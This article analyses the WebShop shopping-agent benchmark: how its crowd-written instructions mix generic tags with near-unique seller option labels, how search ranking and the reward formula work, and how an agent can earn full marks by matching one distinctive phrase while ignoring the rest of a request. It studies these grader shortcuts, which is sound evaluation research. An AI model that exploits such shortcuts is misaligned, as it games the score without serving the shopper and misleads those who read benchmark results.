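# Vague and Over-Specific Instructions in Shopping-Agent Benchmarks, and What the Scores Measure

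## How a shopping benchmark works and where the problem lies

A shopping benchmark tests AI agents, here meaning programs in which a language model reads a web page and decides what to type or click next. The agent receives a written request, called the instruction, then searches a simulated shop, picks a product and buys it. A grader, usually a computer program, compares the purchase with the request and gives it a score. Researchers repeat this over hundreds of instructions and publish the average score, which readers tend to take as a measure of how well the agent understands what people ask for.

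WebShop is the most widely used test of this kind. To build it, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) copied 1.18 million product listings from amazon.com, covering fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food, and paid crowd workers to write 12,087 instructions, each for one particular product. The instructions average about sixteen words, and 500 of them serve as the test. The group wanted language as messy as that of a real shop, and scores that a computer could calculate without a human judge. The second aim explains much of the design, because a program can only check a purchase against facts already recorded about the product.

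Papers on training language agents were still reporting results on WebShop, a test from 2022, in late 2026. They include *TIGPO* (2026) in September, *TrajEvolve* (2026) in October and *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) in November. All three pair it with ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. ALFWorld also has a shortcut. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) showed that a player can win every time using only the list of available actions, so it matters a good deal whether WebShop measures what it seems to.

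### From instruction to purchase

The shop has four kinds of page, and the page decides what the agent can do.

| Page | What it shows | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A search bar | Type a query |
| Results | Matching products, ten at a time | Open a product, turn the page, go back to the search bar |
| Item | One product, with its price and options | Choose an option, open the description or overview, buy, go back to the search bar |
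| Item-detail | Further text about the product | Return to the item page, go back to the search bar |

Every action is therefore either a search, in the agent's own words, or a click on a button. The search engine returns the 50 products whose text best matches the query. That text includes the options on each product's page, so an agent can search for an option by its wording. The agent receives a reward, a number between 0 and 1, only when it clicks the button to buy, which ends the episode. Training papers usually also limit the number of steps; *RELACE* (2026), for instance, stops an episode after fifteen.

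Yao and colleagues illustrate the task with a request for a small portable folding desk that comes fully assembled. The agent types a query and opens one of the results, a $109 folding table offered in black, khaki and white. It clicks a colour, opens the description and overview pages, then returns to the item page and buys the table. It receives a reward of 1.0, the maximum.

Other episodes are shorter. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) includes one in which the agent is instructed to buy a noise-cancelling USB microphone from the brand Cosycost for less than 60 dollars. The agent searches for roughly those words, opens the first result and buys it. Those three actions also earn 1.0. The paper's prompt let the agent skip checking the description and attributes, and it didn't need to check them here because the product's title contained everything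 in the request except the price, which was shown beside it.

### What the grader compares

Each product page has a record that the agent never sees. For the folding desk, it lists the attributes "steel pipe", "no assembly" and "portable". An attribute is a short phrase describing a property of the product, and the grader uses it to award marks. An option is a choice the buyer makes on the product page, such as a colour or size, and the agent can see all the options once it opens the page. In another of Yao and colleagues' examples, the instruction asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain and have puffy soles, at under 90 dollars. The option is the colour, "black and blue", and the attributes are "waterproof" and "soft sole". Neither attribute phrase appears in the instruction, so the agent has to infer the properties from the shopper's wording, and the shop may describe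 them differently.

The target product is the catalogue item that the crowd worker based the instruction on. The grader scores every purchase against the target, using a formula that combines attributes, options, price and product type. The agent can earn full marks without buying the target itself. Yao and colleagues point out that many items would satisfy "I want a red shirt", even though the worker who wrote it was looking at one specific shirt. An instruction's valid set is all the products that satisfy it as written, and may contain one product or thousands.

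WebShop papers report two figures. The task score is the average reward over all test instructions, multiplied by 100. The success rate is the share of instructions on which the agent earned the full reward of 1. The task score can be much higher than the success rate because the grader gives partial credit to a purchase that meets only some of the requirements. In the original paper, a simple rule pastes the whole instruction into the search bar and buys the first result without choosing any options. It got a task score of 45.6 and a success rate of 9.6%, compared with 82.1 and 59.6% for skilled human shoppers.

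### The weakness the authors described

Yao and colleagues describe the central problem in the WebShop paper's appendix on limitations. They write that attributes are "simple and sometimes too generic", such as "easy to use", while options "might get too specific", such as "d17(dedicated right, back)". Few people could guess what that string refers to, and probably few products have it. An agent might therefore use single-cue matching, finding the product by the unusual option alone and ignoring the rest of the instruction.

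The paper says only that an agent "might sometimes" do this. It does not count how many instructions allow it or test whether the paper's own agents did it. The scores can't show this either. If one agent checks every requirement and another recognises a single odd string, but both buy the same product with the same options, they get the same reward, in total and on each component. *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment*, a follow-up from the same group, tries to fix three other shortcomings: how well the reward agrees with human judgement, what content the shop lacks, and how much human work the instructions require.

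There is still some reason to take the possibility seriously. In their guide for human shoppers, Yao and colleagues advise that if the options on a page match the instruction word for word, "you've likely found the right product". That is sensible advice for getting a high score in this shop. They also tell shoppers to check that the product's text covers everything else in the instruction, but an agent, or a person in a hurry, could skip that step.

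A request printed in *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025) contains both vague and over-specific wording. The shopper wants a hair treatment free of sulfates and parabens, "of high quality", in a bottle with 60 capsules, for less than 50 dollars. One agent put nearly all of this into its query, opened a product, clicked the option "1 bottle + 60 capsules" and bought it for a reward of 1.0. "High quality" probably did little to narrow the search, since sellers rarely describe their products as low quality. The capsules seem to have been the useful clue. The episode, which the paper prints in shortened form, doesn't show whether the agent also confirmed that the product was free of sulfates, and neither does the reward.

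The same paper shows a second agent failing on this instruction, even though its query also included "60 capsules". The agent looked through the results, saw no title that mentioned capsules, and kept turning pages until it ran out of steps. The option was visible only on the product's own page. A distinctive phrase can make a product easier to find, but the agent still has to search well and open the right page.

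### Generic, over-specific and missing requirements

An instruction can go wrong in at least three ways, and they affect the score differently, so "vague instructions" is too broad a label.

A requirement is generic when it is true of so many products, or so loosely defined, that it hardly narrows the choice. In an episode from *ReSpAct* (2024), a paper on agents that can talk to the user, the shopper wants a toothbrush that is easy to carry and costs less than 40 dollars. From the list of results alone, the agent notes that two of the products are easy to carry and decides to look at one of them first. It may well be right, but almost any toothbrush is easy to carry, so the requirement excludes very little. A grader still has to decide which toothbrushes count, and in WebShop it does so by looking up hidden attributes rather than judging whether a toothbrush fits in a bag.

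An over-specific requirement has the opposite effect, because its wording occurs on so few products that it nearly identifies the target by itself. The options that worried Yao and colleagues do this, and a brand or product name in the instruction can too. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) prints a WebShop instruction for "albert's chocolate ice cubes 60 count tray", which should also be traditional, old and individually wrapped, and cost less than 60 dollars. The agent's query kept the name, the count and "individually wrapped", but dropped "traditional" and "old". The first result was still Albert's Chocolate Ice Cubes 60 Count Tray, at 29.88 dollars. A purchase at this point would measure the agent's ability to copy a name into a search bar more than its handling of the other adjectives.

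An instruction can also omit a requirement that the shopper has. *ChatShop* (Chen, Wiseman and Dhingra, 2024) created such cases on purpose by cutting WebShop instructions, including one for a pair of blue non-slip sandals in size 5.5, down to little more than the type of product. The shopper still wants blue sandals in size 5.5, and the grader still scores against those requirements. An agent that buys black ones in size 8 has followed the shortened instruction, but the shopper cannot wear them. Because the missing details are not in the text, the agent has to ask for them or guess, however carefully it reads.

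Generic and missing requirements are the pair most often confused, because both leave the agent with a long list of products that fit the words. The difference is in what the shopper wants. In the red shirt example, if the shopper would be happy with any red shirt, the instruction is complete and has a large valid set. If the shopper takes a medium and forgot to say so, the same instruction is underspecified. Nobody can tell from the text alone which case applies, so a benchmark has to specify what its imaginary shopper wants.

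One instruction can have more than one of these faults, as the hair treatment does with its generic "high quality" and its very specific 60 capsules. This combination matters most for WebShop. The generic phrase gives the agent little to work with, while the specific one nearly identifies the product, so an agent seeking reward has a strong incentive to rely on the specific detail. This probably raises the scores of agents that read only part of the request. Missing requirements tend to lower scores, because even an agent that reads every word will lose marks where the grader checks for wishes that the instruction leaves out. An average over 500 instructions doesn't show how large either effect is.

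## How the instructions are written

Yao and colleagues started with products, each tagged with attributes from a short shared list. Many products also had options in the seller's own words. Crowd workers used this material to write the shoppers' requests, and most of the finished tasks also have a price limit. Most of the generic and over-specific wording comes from how the group picked the tags and how sellers label their options.

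Starting from a product guarantees that the shop contains at least one right answer. In *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of having a language model invent WebShop training tasks. Fewer than 30% of the examples were valid when the model proposed a task before exploring the shop, compared with 85% when it explored first and then wrote an instruction for what it had done. A valid example needed both a feasible request and a series of actions that carried it out, so part of the gap may come from failed attempts at feasible requests rather than from impossible requests. The drawback of starting from a product is that the writer sees the catalogue's wording, which a real shopper usually doesn't.

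### Attributes

The attributes come from the catalogue's own text. A program listed the pairs of neighbouring words in product titles and descriptions and scored them with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a standard measure of how characteristic a phrase is of a text. In its basic form, the score of a phrase t in a listing d is

tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × log(N / df(t))

where tf(t, d) is the number of times the phrase occurs in the listing, N is the number of listings, and df(t) is the number of listings that contain the phrase. A phrase that occurs in every listing scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. In a category of 100,000 listings, a phrase found in 1,000 of them gets a multiplier of about 4.6 (using natural logarithms), and a phrase found in 90,000 gets about 0.1.

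This penalises nearly universal phrases, but not necessarily other very common ones. Yao and colleagues ranked phrases by category but do not say how they combined a phrase's scores across listings. If they added them up, and each phrase occurs about once per listing, the total is df × log(N / df), which is highest for phrases that occur in about 37% of listings. With 100,000 listings (N), a phrase found in 30,000 of them (df) would total about 36,000, and one found in 300 would total about 1,700, so a common stock phrase would easily outrank a rare, informative one.

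The group next reviewed the top 200 phrases in each of the five categories by hand. This left 670 attributes from at most 1,000 candidates. Each product has 3.1 of these attributes on average.

To stay in, a phrase had to describe a product in at least one of four ways:

| Use | What the phrase describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IsGoodFor | What the product suits | "dry skin", for make-up |
| HasA | What it has or contains | "hyaluronic acid" |
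| WhichIs | A quality it has | "long lasting" |
| IsA | The kind of thing it is | "laundry bag" |

The "dry skin" example is the group's own, and the other three are WebShop tags that seem to fit. The reviewers rejected "oz ml" and "men women" because nobody could understand them, and "hair color" because it fit none of the four uses.

Yao and colleagues say they kept only "specific" phrases, but they checked whether a phrase could complete a description of a product, which has little to do with how many products the description fits. "Easy to use" passes this filter because "a brush which is easy to use" is a good description, and "high quality" passes too. To remove the generic phrases, they would have needed a different check, such as counting the products each phrase covers, or asking two people to sort products by the phrase and seeing whether they agreed.

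The public dataset *webshop_benchmark*, which iruno posted on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, lists the worker's sentence, tags, options and price limit for each of the 12,087 instructions. Some tags are shortened, such as "easy use" for "easy to use" and "ready eat" for "ready to eat", probably because the software dropped short common words before pairing the rest. One of the remaining tags, "blouse hosiery", makes no more sense than "men women" and seems to come from laundry bags whose titles list the garments they can hold.

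It is less clear who attached the tags to the products. In his master's thesis, *Learning Language through Interactions with the Digital World* (2023), WebShop co-author John Yang describes human workers choosing suitable tags from the pool. But 3.1 tags for each of 1.18 million products makes about 3.7 million tags, so software probably attached most of them by finding the phrase in the listing. In that case, a "high quality" tag means only that the seller used those words.

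### Options

The catalogue has 842,849 different option strings, over a thousand times the number of attributes. Yao and colleagues do not describe any manual review of these strings, and most of the text appears to be as the sellers typed it.

Sellers write these labels for buyers who are already on the product page, usually with a photograph beside the label. A label only has to distinguish one version of the product from the others there. "D17(dedicated right, back)" presumably does this well enough, though it is obscure to anyone who hasn't seen the page.

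Many options are ordinary, such as "large", "black" or "8". Some combine a size with a quantity, as in "4 ounce (pack of 6)". Others attach a stock code to a colour or pattern, as in "z05-blue" and "lemon2lop5557", and a few are only a code, such as the colour "d" for a set of make-up brushes and "color17" for a pair of curtains. So only some options are over-specific, whereas the attributes all come from the same small pool.

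Yao and colleagues report an average of 0.67 options per product, so at least a third of the products have none, whichever way options are counted. The average probably counts kinds of option, such as size or colour, rather than individual labels, because 842,849 different labels across 1.18 million products would average at least 0.71. Requests for products without options have to rely on the tags, the product type, the price and whatever the worker borrows from the title.

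### The rules for workers

Yao and colleagues hired the writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They approved 213 workers after a trial of two to five examples and paid 15 cents per instruction. Each worker saw a product's title, category, tags and options, and had to write a request to a shopping assistant with "human-level smartness".

Workers had to include at least one tag in the request, and more where suitable. For some products, this makes a generic phrase unavoidable. The sample task on the form is a spatula for hair-removal cream, and its tags include "easy apply", "eco friendly", "non toxic", "high quality" and "beauty salon". None of these narrows the choice of spatulas very much.

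The request also had to include at least one option, with one choice for each kind, such as one size and one colour. As a result, the request contains the sellers' labels for those options.

Workers had to avoid using too much of the title. This rule makes sense, since Yao and colleagues note elsewhere that searching for a product's name almost always returns that product first. But according to the form, a good instruction should also let the assistant find the intended product. These rules conflict because workers could use little of the title, and the tags they were allowed to use rarely identify a product. The option label is often the only permitted text that does, so a conscientious worker has a reason to copy it exactly. Yao and colleagues do not draw this connection, but it would explain why so many instructions combine one vague phrase with one very precise one.

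On 11 April 2022 the group added a notice to the form telling workers they could paraphrase tags and options to sound more natural. Two days later it added another, asking them not to copy the whole title and to take from it only what was needed to show the kind of product. The timing suggests that workers had copied too much in the early instructions.

Paraphrasing can make an over-specific option less specific, but it leaves a vague requirement vague. Changing "z05-blue" to "blue" removes the part that made the label distinctive. When a worker changes "easy use" to "simple to operate", the agent's reading task gets harder, but the requirement is no clearer. Paraphrasing was optional, and no other rule worked against over-specific options.

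### What the workers wrote

The records show how differently people applied these rules.

| Tag | Options | What the worker asked for |
|---|---|---|
| high quality | dachshund sailors nautical dog pattern | A high quality shower cap in a nautical dog pattern |
| living room | lemon2lop5557; 52x96in | A lemon living room curtain, 52 by 96 inches |
| eye shadow | d | A brush set for eyeshadow, in color "d" |
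| dust proof | pink sky | Most of the title of a PlayStation 5 dust-cover set, plus "sky pink" |
| ankle strap | red; 9 | Women's summer sandals with a buckled ankle strap |

The shower cap request again pairs a generic tag with a very unusual option. Even when paraphrased, the option probably matches few products, because it describes nautical dogs. The curtain request is much better because the worker dropped the stock code and kept the words a shopper might say. For the brush request, the worker had only a code to keep. The worker who wrote the dust-cover request copied the title despite the rule against it, so the tag and the option are hardly needed to find the product.

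The request for sandals has a different fault. Its record requires red and size 9, but the request mentions neither. The worker seems to have selected the options on the form and then left them out of the sentence. Another request is only for a bookshelf speaker, but its record also requires "high performance" and a white walnut finish. These instructions are underspecified by accident. Other requests contradict their records. One is for dining chairs in a set of two, as in the product's title, but the recorded option is a set of four.

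Workers also tended to do the minimum. Among the 100 training records numbered 1,700 to 1,799, 68 have only one attribute and 21 have no option. This suggests that the advice to include more tags had a limited effect, although 100 consecutive records are not a proper sample of all 12,087. The limited effect isn't surprising, since workers earned 15 cents a sentence.

The style is also less varied than one would expect from 213 workers. Six people wrote 46 of those 100 instructions, and one of them began six out of seven of their instructions with "I want to find".

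### The price limit

Every price limit has to be higher than the target's price, so the target always qualifies. The public records include each instruction as the worker wrote it and a second version that usually ends with "and price lower than" and a figure. The identical wording suggests that a program added the ending. A few records have a limit of a million dollars, and their instructions don't mention a price.

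The price limit comes from the target product's price rather than a shopper's budget, and how much it narrows the choice varies a great deal. One instruction asks for a fluoride-free toothpaste for less than 60 dollars and another for a fresh-breath toothpaste for less than 70, which can't exclude many toothpastes. A limit just above the price of a cheap target would exclude far more.

### Instructions assembled by a program

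A program can also write the whole sentence by putting catalogue phrases into a template. Yang, Kang and colleagues quote an instruction as typical of their WebShop test tasks, "Find me double sided, machine washable decorative pillows with printing technology". It then gives the size as "size: 28" x 28"" and sets a price limit of 30 dollars. They don't say how the instruction was written, but it looks program-generated. The descriptions read like a list of tags, and few people would ask a shop assistant for something by saying "with size" followed by a catalogue field.

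Human-written instructions test whether an agent can connect ordinary language with catalogue language. One worker wrote "5xl" for the option "5x-large", another wrote "five and a half" for "5.5", and a third asked for a blue sofa when the option was "navy". The instructions also contain spelling mistakes, such as "fax fur" for "faux fur" and "leaving room" for "living room". An agent that only matches strings will miss some of these connections, but one that understands the request has a good chance of making them.

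When an instruction comes from a template, an agent can often copy its phrases into the search bar and then click the button with the same label. The agent still has to search well, open the right page, compare similar products and check the price, but the task is a weak test of whether it can interpret a paraphrase. Over-specific options are also easier to identify, because no worker has shortened "z05-blue" to "blue".

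The advantage of templates is that a program can include every tag and option the grader will check, which avoids accidents like the sandals and the dining chairs. A failure is then more likely to be the agent's fault. An agent that does worse on human-written instructions may have trouble with paraphrase, or it may be losing marks on requests that don't match their records, and the score alone doesn't show which. Scores on the two kinds of instruction are therefore not comparable, and a paper needs to state which kind it used.

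Using a language model to write the instructions might not remove the imbalance between tags and options. In Yang and colleagues' training method, a model writes an instruction after it finishes shopping. They instruct the model to describe the product in general terms without naming it, but to include a price limit and every option it clicked. These rules are close to the ones Yao and colleagues gave their workers, and the options again probably provide most of the detail that identifies the product.

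### Automating the tags

People wrote the 12,087 instructions, which cover about 1% of the catalogue. At 15 cents each, instructions for the rest would cost about $175,000, before any checking. In *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment*, members of the WebShop group therefore tried to automate product tagging, the first stage, as a step towards automating the instructions.

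Yang's thesis describes how the group took T5, an existing language model that turns one text into another, and trained it further on pairs from WebShop. The input was a product's title, description and features, and the correct output was a list of five of its attributes. They tried four model sizes and between 50 and 8,000 training examples, and tested on 1,000 other products. The largest version, T5-3B, reached 72.22% accuracy after training on 2,000 examples. Accuracy here means the overlap between the predicted attributes and the recorded ones, so the model got roughly 3.6 out of five right on average.

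That result is useful for tagging new products cheaply, but the predicted tags are no more informative than WebShop's existing ones, because the model learned from those. Even with 100% accuracy, it would reproduce their generic phrases. If the record for a spatula lists "high quality", the model is scored as correct for predicting that phrase. A more precise phrase that is missing from the record would count as a mistake, even if it described the spatula better.

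Yang also considers having a model write the instructions from a product's text, attributes, options and price. Yang warns that a model trained to extract phrases might limit the instructions to "a finite set of learned templates". A model that composes more freely could write richer requests, but Yang expects it would need more human-written examples, an expense the group was trying to avoid.

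## How one phrase can identify the product

Yao and colleagues had workers write each request from the target product's record, so the target always satisfies the request under the grader's scoring. An agent that buys the target therefore gets credit for every attribute in the request, including any it never read.

Let U be the set of attributes recorded for an instruction, and T the set recorded for its target. Yang states the rule as U ⊆ T, which means that every attribute in U is also in T. The grader gives attribute marks for the share of U that the purchased product has:

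attribute score = |U ∩ Y| / |U|

Here Y is the set of attributes of the purchased product, U ∩ Y is the set of attributes in both U and Y, and the bars mean the number of attributes in a set. If the agent buys the target, Y equals T. Since T contains all of U, the overlap is U and the score is 1, regardless of how the agent found the product.

Buying the target also passes the price and product type checks. The target is always within the price limit, and the grader checks the type by comparing the purchase with the target, which are the same product here.

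Options are different, because the agent has to click them. The simple rule never clicks one, so its option score was zero. An agent that recognises the target by its option label already knows which button to click. If the instruction has only one option, one phrase is enough for full marks. If it has two, such as the curtain's "lemon2lop5557" and "52x96in", the agent has to click both, although the stock code alone would probably be enough to identify the product. In both cases, the agent can ignore the attributes and the price limit.

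### How much a phrase narrows the choice

The shortcut only works if the phrase is rare enough. To measure this, take the share p of the catalogue that a phrase fits and convert it to bits:

bits = −log2(p)

Each bit of information halves the number of candidates, so a phrase that carries two bits leaves a quarter of them. Picking one product out of 1,181,436 takes about 20.2 bits, and a phrase that fits only one product provides all of those bits.

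The average attribute provides only 7.8 bits, which is far fewer. The catalogue's roughly 3.7 million tags are divided among 670 attributes, so an attribute fits about 5,500 products on average.

| Phrase | Products it fits | Share of the catalogue | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option label found on one product | 1 | 0.00008% | 20.2 |
| Option label found on ten products | 10 | 0.0008% | 16.9 |
| Average attribute | about 5,500 | 0.46% | 7.8 |
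| Very generic attribute (illustrative) | about 295,000 | 25% | 2.0 |

An attribute in an actual instruction probably provides less than 7.8 bits of information. Workers chose from the tags on the product they were shown, so tags that are on more products came up more often. If, for example, 67 of the 670 attributes accounted for half of all the tags, each of these would fit about 27,000 products, and each of the others about 3,000. A tag picked at random from the 3.7 million would then fit about 15,000 products on average, nearly three times the figure in the table. The real proportions may be quite different, but any uneven spread would raise the average above the table's figure.

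The WebShop paper gives no count for "easy to use", so the 25% in the last row is only a guess at the share of products a very generic phrase might match. The share also depends on whether one counts the products tagged "easy use", which matter to the grader, or the products that are in fact easy to use, which matter to the shopper. The second group is probably much larger, since many sellers of easy-to-use brushes never say so.

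There is no equivalent average for options, because the published figure of 0.67 per product seems to count only fields such as size or colour, but a rough range is possible. If each field had five values, the catalogue would contain about 4 million option labels in total. Each of the 842,849 different labels would then appear on about five products and provide 17.9 bits of information. With 20 values per field, each label would appear on about 19 products and provide 15.9 bits. Under either assumption, the average option label narrows the choice far more than the average attribute. Individual labels vary widely, since labels like "black" must be on a great many products and most of the others must then be on very few.

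The bits from two phrases can be added together only if the phrases are independent, and often they aren't. "Hyaluronic acid" already suggests a beauty product, so adding "skin care" narrows the choice less than "skin care" would alone. The number of bits the next phrase adds depends on the share of the remaining products it fits.

A request might ask for an easy-to-use product of a particular type. Yang's appendix reports 313 sub-categories, which would hold about 3,800 products each if they were equal in size. If "easy to use" fits a quarter of the products in one sub-category, about 940 remain. If the request also includes an option label that occurs on only one product, that label reduces the 940 to one. But if the agent uses the label first, only one product remains, and "easy to use" already describes it. The phrase then adds zero bits of information, so reading it cannot improve the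 purchase.

### Why the search engine helps

An agent doesn't even have to notice which phrase is distinctive, because the search engine can do it. WebShop uses BM25, a standard formula for ranking texts by the words they share with a query. For each query word that a listing contains, BM25 adds an amount to the listing's score. This amount grows with the number of times the word appears in the listing, but it levels off quickly, so a seller gains little by writing "easy" twelve times. It is also multiplied by a weight for rarity, which in a common version of the formula is

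weight = ln((N + 1) / (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of listings and n is the number that contain the word. Except for very rare words, this is almost exactly the word's value in bits multiplied by 0.69. In WebShop's catalogue, a word found in one listing has a weight of 13.6, a word found in 5,500 listings has a weight of 5.4, and a word found in a quarter of them has a weight of 1.4.

Suppose an agent searches for "living room curtain lemon2lop5557". If "living" is in 100,000 listings, "room" in 150,000 and "curtain" in 10,000, their weights are 2.5, 2.1 and 4.8, a total of about 9.3. These counts are made up, but their order of magnitude seems reasonable. The stock code has a weight of 13.6 if it is on only one product. The target contains all four words, so it scores about 22.9, while other living-room curtains score about 9.3. An agent that pastes the whole request into the search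 bar and opens the first result would therefore be relying on the stock code without having identified it as the useful cue.

This works only when the query and the listing contain the same words, and in WebShop they often don't. One of Yang's examples is a request for white blackout shades, 66 inches wide and 66 inches high. A human expert first searched with the words "inches", "width" and "height", opened a product and went back. The expert then searched for "66 x 66 blackout shades", which led to a product with the option `66"w x 66"h`. Yang explains that product texts often abbreviate these words, so including them in the query doesn't help find the right listing.

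Paraphrase causes the same problem, because an agent given only "blue" cannot infer the search term "z05-blue". Errors can do more harm. The misspelling "fax fur" adds the word "fax", which probably occurs mostly in listings for fax machines and their supplies, and BM25 weights it heavily because it is rare. Even a correct word can skew the search results if shoppers use it more than sellers do. "Dollars" may be one such word, and it appears in most of the instructions because of the price limit.

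Ordinary sizes and colours fail to identify the product for a different reason. "Large" and "black" match the listing, but they also match thousands of others. The agent therefore has to narrow the choice by product type and attributes, and the size or colour is useful only once the agent has opened a product page.

### The advice for human shoppers

In their guide for human shoppers, Yao and colleagues say that a word-for-word option match is a likely sign of the right product. Shoppers earned 70 cents per task regardless of their scores, but only workers who averaged more than 0.75 on five trial tasks could take part. The guide is therefore good evidence of what its writers thought would earn a high score.

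The reliability of such a match depends on how many products share the label. If n products have it and the shopper knows nothing else, each has a 1/n chance of being the target. That chance is probably close to 1 for "lemon2lop5557", and it is close to 0 for "black". The advice can still work for common labels if the shopper has already narrowed the choice with other words or if the grader would accept another product.

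The guide's example of a good search leaves out the option, which in this case is the size. The instruction asks for a size 9.5 rubber-soled hiking shoe made of lightweight vinyl acetate. The first recommended query keeps the material and the sole, and the last one is "lightweight climbing shoe vinyl". Leaving out the size makes sense because many shoes come in a 9.5, while few listings mention vinyl acetate. The attributes therefore narrow this search more than the option would, which is the opposite of the shortcut.

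Another human episode that Yang prints shows how little the score depends on checking. The shopper wanted a hand-painted pillow cover, 20 by 20 inches, in "gingko light", and put nearly all of this into the query. One of the search results had an option called "nudes (gingko light)". The shopper opened this product first, read its description and overview, and looked at several other products before returning to it, clicking the size and colour, and buying it. The purchase took 17 actions and earned a reward of 1.0. Clicking the same two options and buying the product straight away would also have earned 1.0.

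An agent trained on WebShop typed almost the same query but bought a different pillow cover, chose no options, and scored 0.25. Including the distinctive phrase in the query isn't enough if the agent doesn't then look for it on the page.

### How often another product will do

No one has published a count of the instructions that contain a phrase identifying the target, but the search results give a rough upper limit. Yang reports that when the whole instruction is the query, the target is among the first ten results nearly a third of the time and missing from all 50 results more than half of the time.

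If an instruction contained a word that occurs only in the target's listing, BM25 would very likely put the target in the top 50, so probably fewer than half of the instructions contain such a word. This upper limit is less certain for phrases, because a label such as "nautical dog pattern" may be on very few products even though each of its words is common. A shopper reading the pages would recognise the label more easily than BM25 does. An agent can also get better results by searching for the label alone than by pasting in the whole instruction, which adds a dozen other words that match the wrong listings.

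We might expect an agent to fail when the target is missing from its search results. To find out how much the agent's success depends on the search and how much on the choice, the group built a program it calls a Choice oracle, which has access to the hidden reward. Given a search query, the oracle opens every result, tries every combination of options and buys whatever earns the highest reward, which can take thousands of steps per instruction. Yang reports the oracle's results on the 500 test instructions for four kinds of query.

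| Query given to the oracle | Task score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The whole instruction | 94.9 | 85.4% |
| Written by a trained language model | 94.5 | 84.2% |
| A human expert's first query | 94.5 | 85.6% |
| A human expert's last query | 95.5 | 87.8% |

The oracle got full marks 85.4% of the time when it used the whole instruction as its query, compared with 9.6% for the simple rule using the same query. Yang concludes that choosing well is a major bottleneck for the agents, and the comparison supports this.

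The target was in the search results less than 50% of the time, so buying it can explain fewer than 50 points of the oracle's 85.4% success rate. The oracle must have earned the other 35.4 points or more by buying a different product, which means that over a third of the instructions have at least one other product that earns full marks.

The true share is probably higher, because this method only finds a second acceptable product when the target is missing. When the target was missing, the oracle succeeded at least 71% of the time (35.4 out of 50, and more if the target was missing more often). That rate can't be applied to all instructions, because targets are most likely to go missing when the request uses ordinary words, and many products fit such requests.

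The 35.4-point gap depends on the ranking figures and the oracle results coming from similar instructions, the same catalogue and the same search engine. Yang doesn't say which instructions the ranking figures cover. With 500 instructions, chance could also move the oracle's success rate by about three points either way. None of this seems likely to remove a gap this large, unless the oracle ran on a much smaller catalogue, where the target would nearly always be in the results.

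Some products counted as different may be the same, because the group removed listings with duplicate titles, but two sellers may list the same curtain under slightly different names. Full marks also show only that the grader accepts the purchase. Some requests mention details missing from their records, like the worker's title words for the PlayStation dust covers, and a product could earn 1.0 without having them. The 35.4 points therefore measure how loose the grader's version of the request is, which may be looser than the request itself.

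The most serious problem is that Yang's thesis contains two sets of oracle results. The main text gives the 85.4% figure, but the appendix and an earlier version of the WebShop paper give 52.6% for the same kind of query. Using 52.6% shrinks the gap to about three points, which leaves little support for the argument.

The higher figure is probably the right one to use. In the main text, the oracle tries "all combinations of options" and takes hundreds or thousands of steps, while in the appendix it tries "all available options" and takes more than a hundred. If the earlier version did not combine options properly, it could not have earned full marks on requests that need both a size and a colour. Yang doesn't explain the difference, so this is a guess. But the best human shopper succeeded on 69.5% of their tasks, while the earlier oracle reached only 61.0% even with the experts' final queries.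 The shopper may have had easier tasks, but a program that tried everything should not do worse than a person.

The shortcut isn't guaranteed to work for these looser instructions, because U ⊆ T holds only for the target, and another product with the right colour may lack one of the attributes. The agent may still pick a product with the right attributes without checking them, because the tags came from the sellers' own wording. A search for "high quality" favours listings that contain those words, and many of them will have the tag. The simple rule scored 66.6 out of 100 on attributes this way, though it never reads a product page before buying.

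With some instructions, an agent can ignore the attributes because one phrase identifies the target, while others are easy to satisfy because many products fit. Nobody has published the share of each. Yao and colleagues released the product and instruction files, so a short program could count how many products carry each option label. The program would need the full catalogue, because the released code loads only 1,000 products by default, and identifying one of those takes only about 10 bits of information.

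## How the reward is calculated and where it misjudges

When the agent clicks the button to buy, WebShop's grader works out what share of the recorded requirements the purchase meets. It then lowers the result if the purchase looks like the wrong kind of product. Yao and colleagues define the reward as

reward = type factor × (matched attributes + matched options + price check) / (attributes + options + 1)

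The denominator is the number of attributes and options in the instruction's record, plus one for the price limit. The price check is 1 if the product costs no more than the limit, and 0 otherwise. The type factor is 1 for the right kind of product and can drop to 0.5, 0.1 or 0 for other kinds.

For example, the shower cap request from the instruction records has one attribute, "high quality", and one option, "dachshund sailors nautical dog pattern". Adding a price limit makes three requirements, each worth a third of the score. The table shows four possible purchases, all within the price limit.

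| Purchase | Attribute | Option | Price | Type factor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cap tagged "high quality", with the dog pattern clicked | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The same cap, with no pattern clicked | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| A cap with the dog pattern clicked, but no "high quality" tag | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| A cushion cover tagged "high quality", with the dog pattern clicked | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

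The second purchase may not come in the pattern the shopper asked for. The third does, and the cap may be just as well made, but its seller didn't write "high quality". Both earn 0.67 because the formula gives a vague attribute the same weight as an option that nearly identifies the product.

Weighting each requirement by how far it narrows the choice would reward an agent that looks only for the pattern even more than equal weights do. If "high quality" fits a quarter of the catalogue, it provides 2 bits of information, while a pattern label found on one product provides 20.2, so the pattern would earn about 91% of the marks for those two requirements. Rarity is also a poor guide to importance. A shopper with sensitive skin may care much more about "fragrance free" than about a colour, however many products are fragrance free. Equal weights are crude, but choosing better ones would require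 knowing what the shopper cares about, which WebShop's records don't include.

The weight of a phrase also depends on how many attributes and options the record lists. "High quality" counts for half the score if it is the only attribute and there are no options, but a sixth if it is one of three attributes and there are two options.

### The price check

The price limit counts as much as any other requirement, but an agent can usually meet it without looking at prices. The simple rule, which buys the first search result, passed the price check 86.0% of the time in Yang's breakdown of the scores. An agent that the group trained to imitate human shoppers passed 84.0% of the time, and human experts passed 97.7% of the time.

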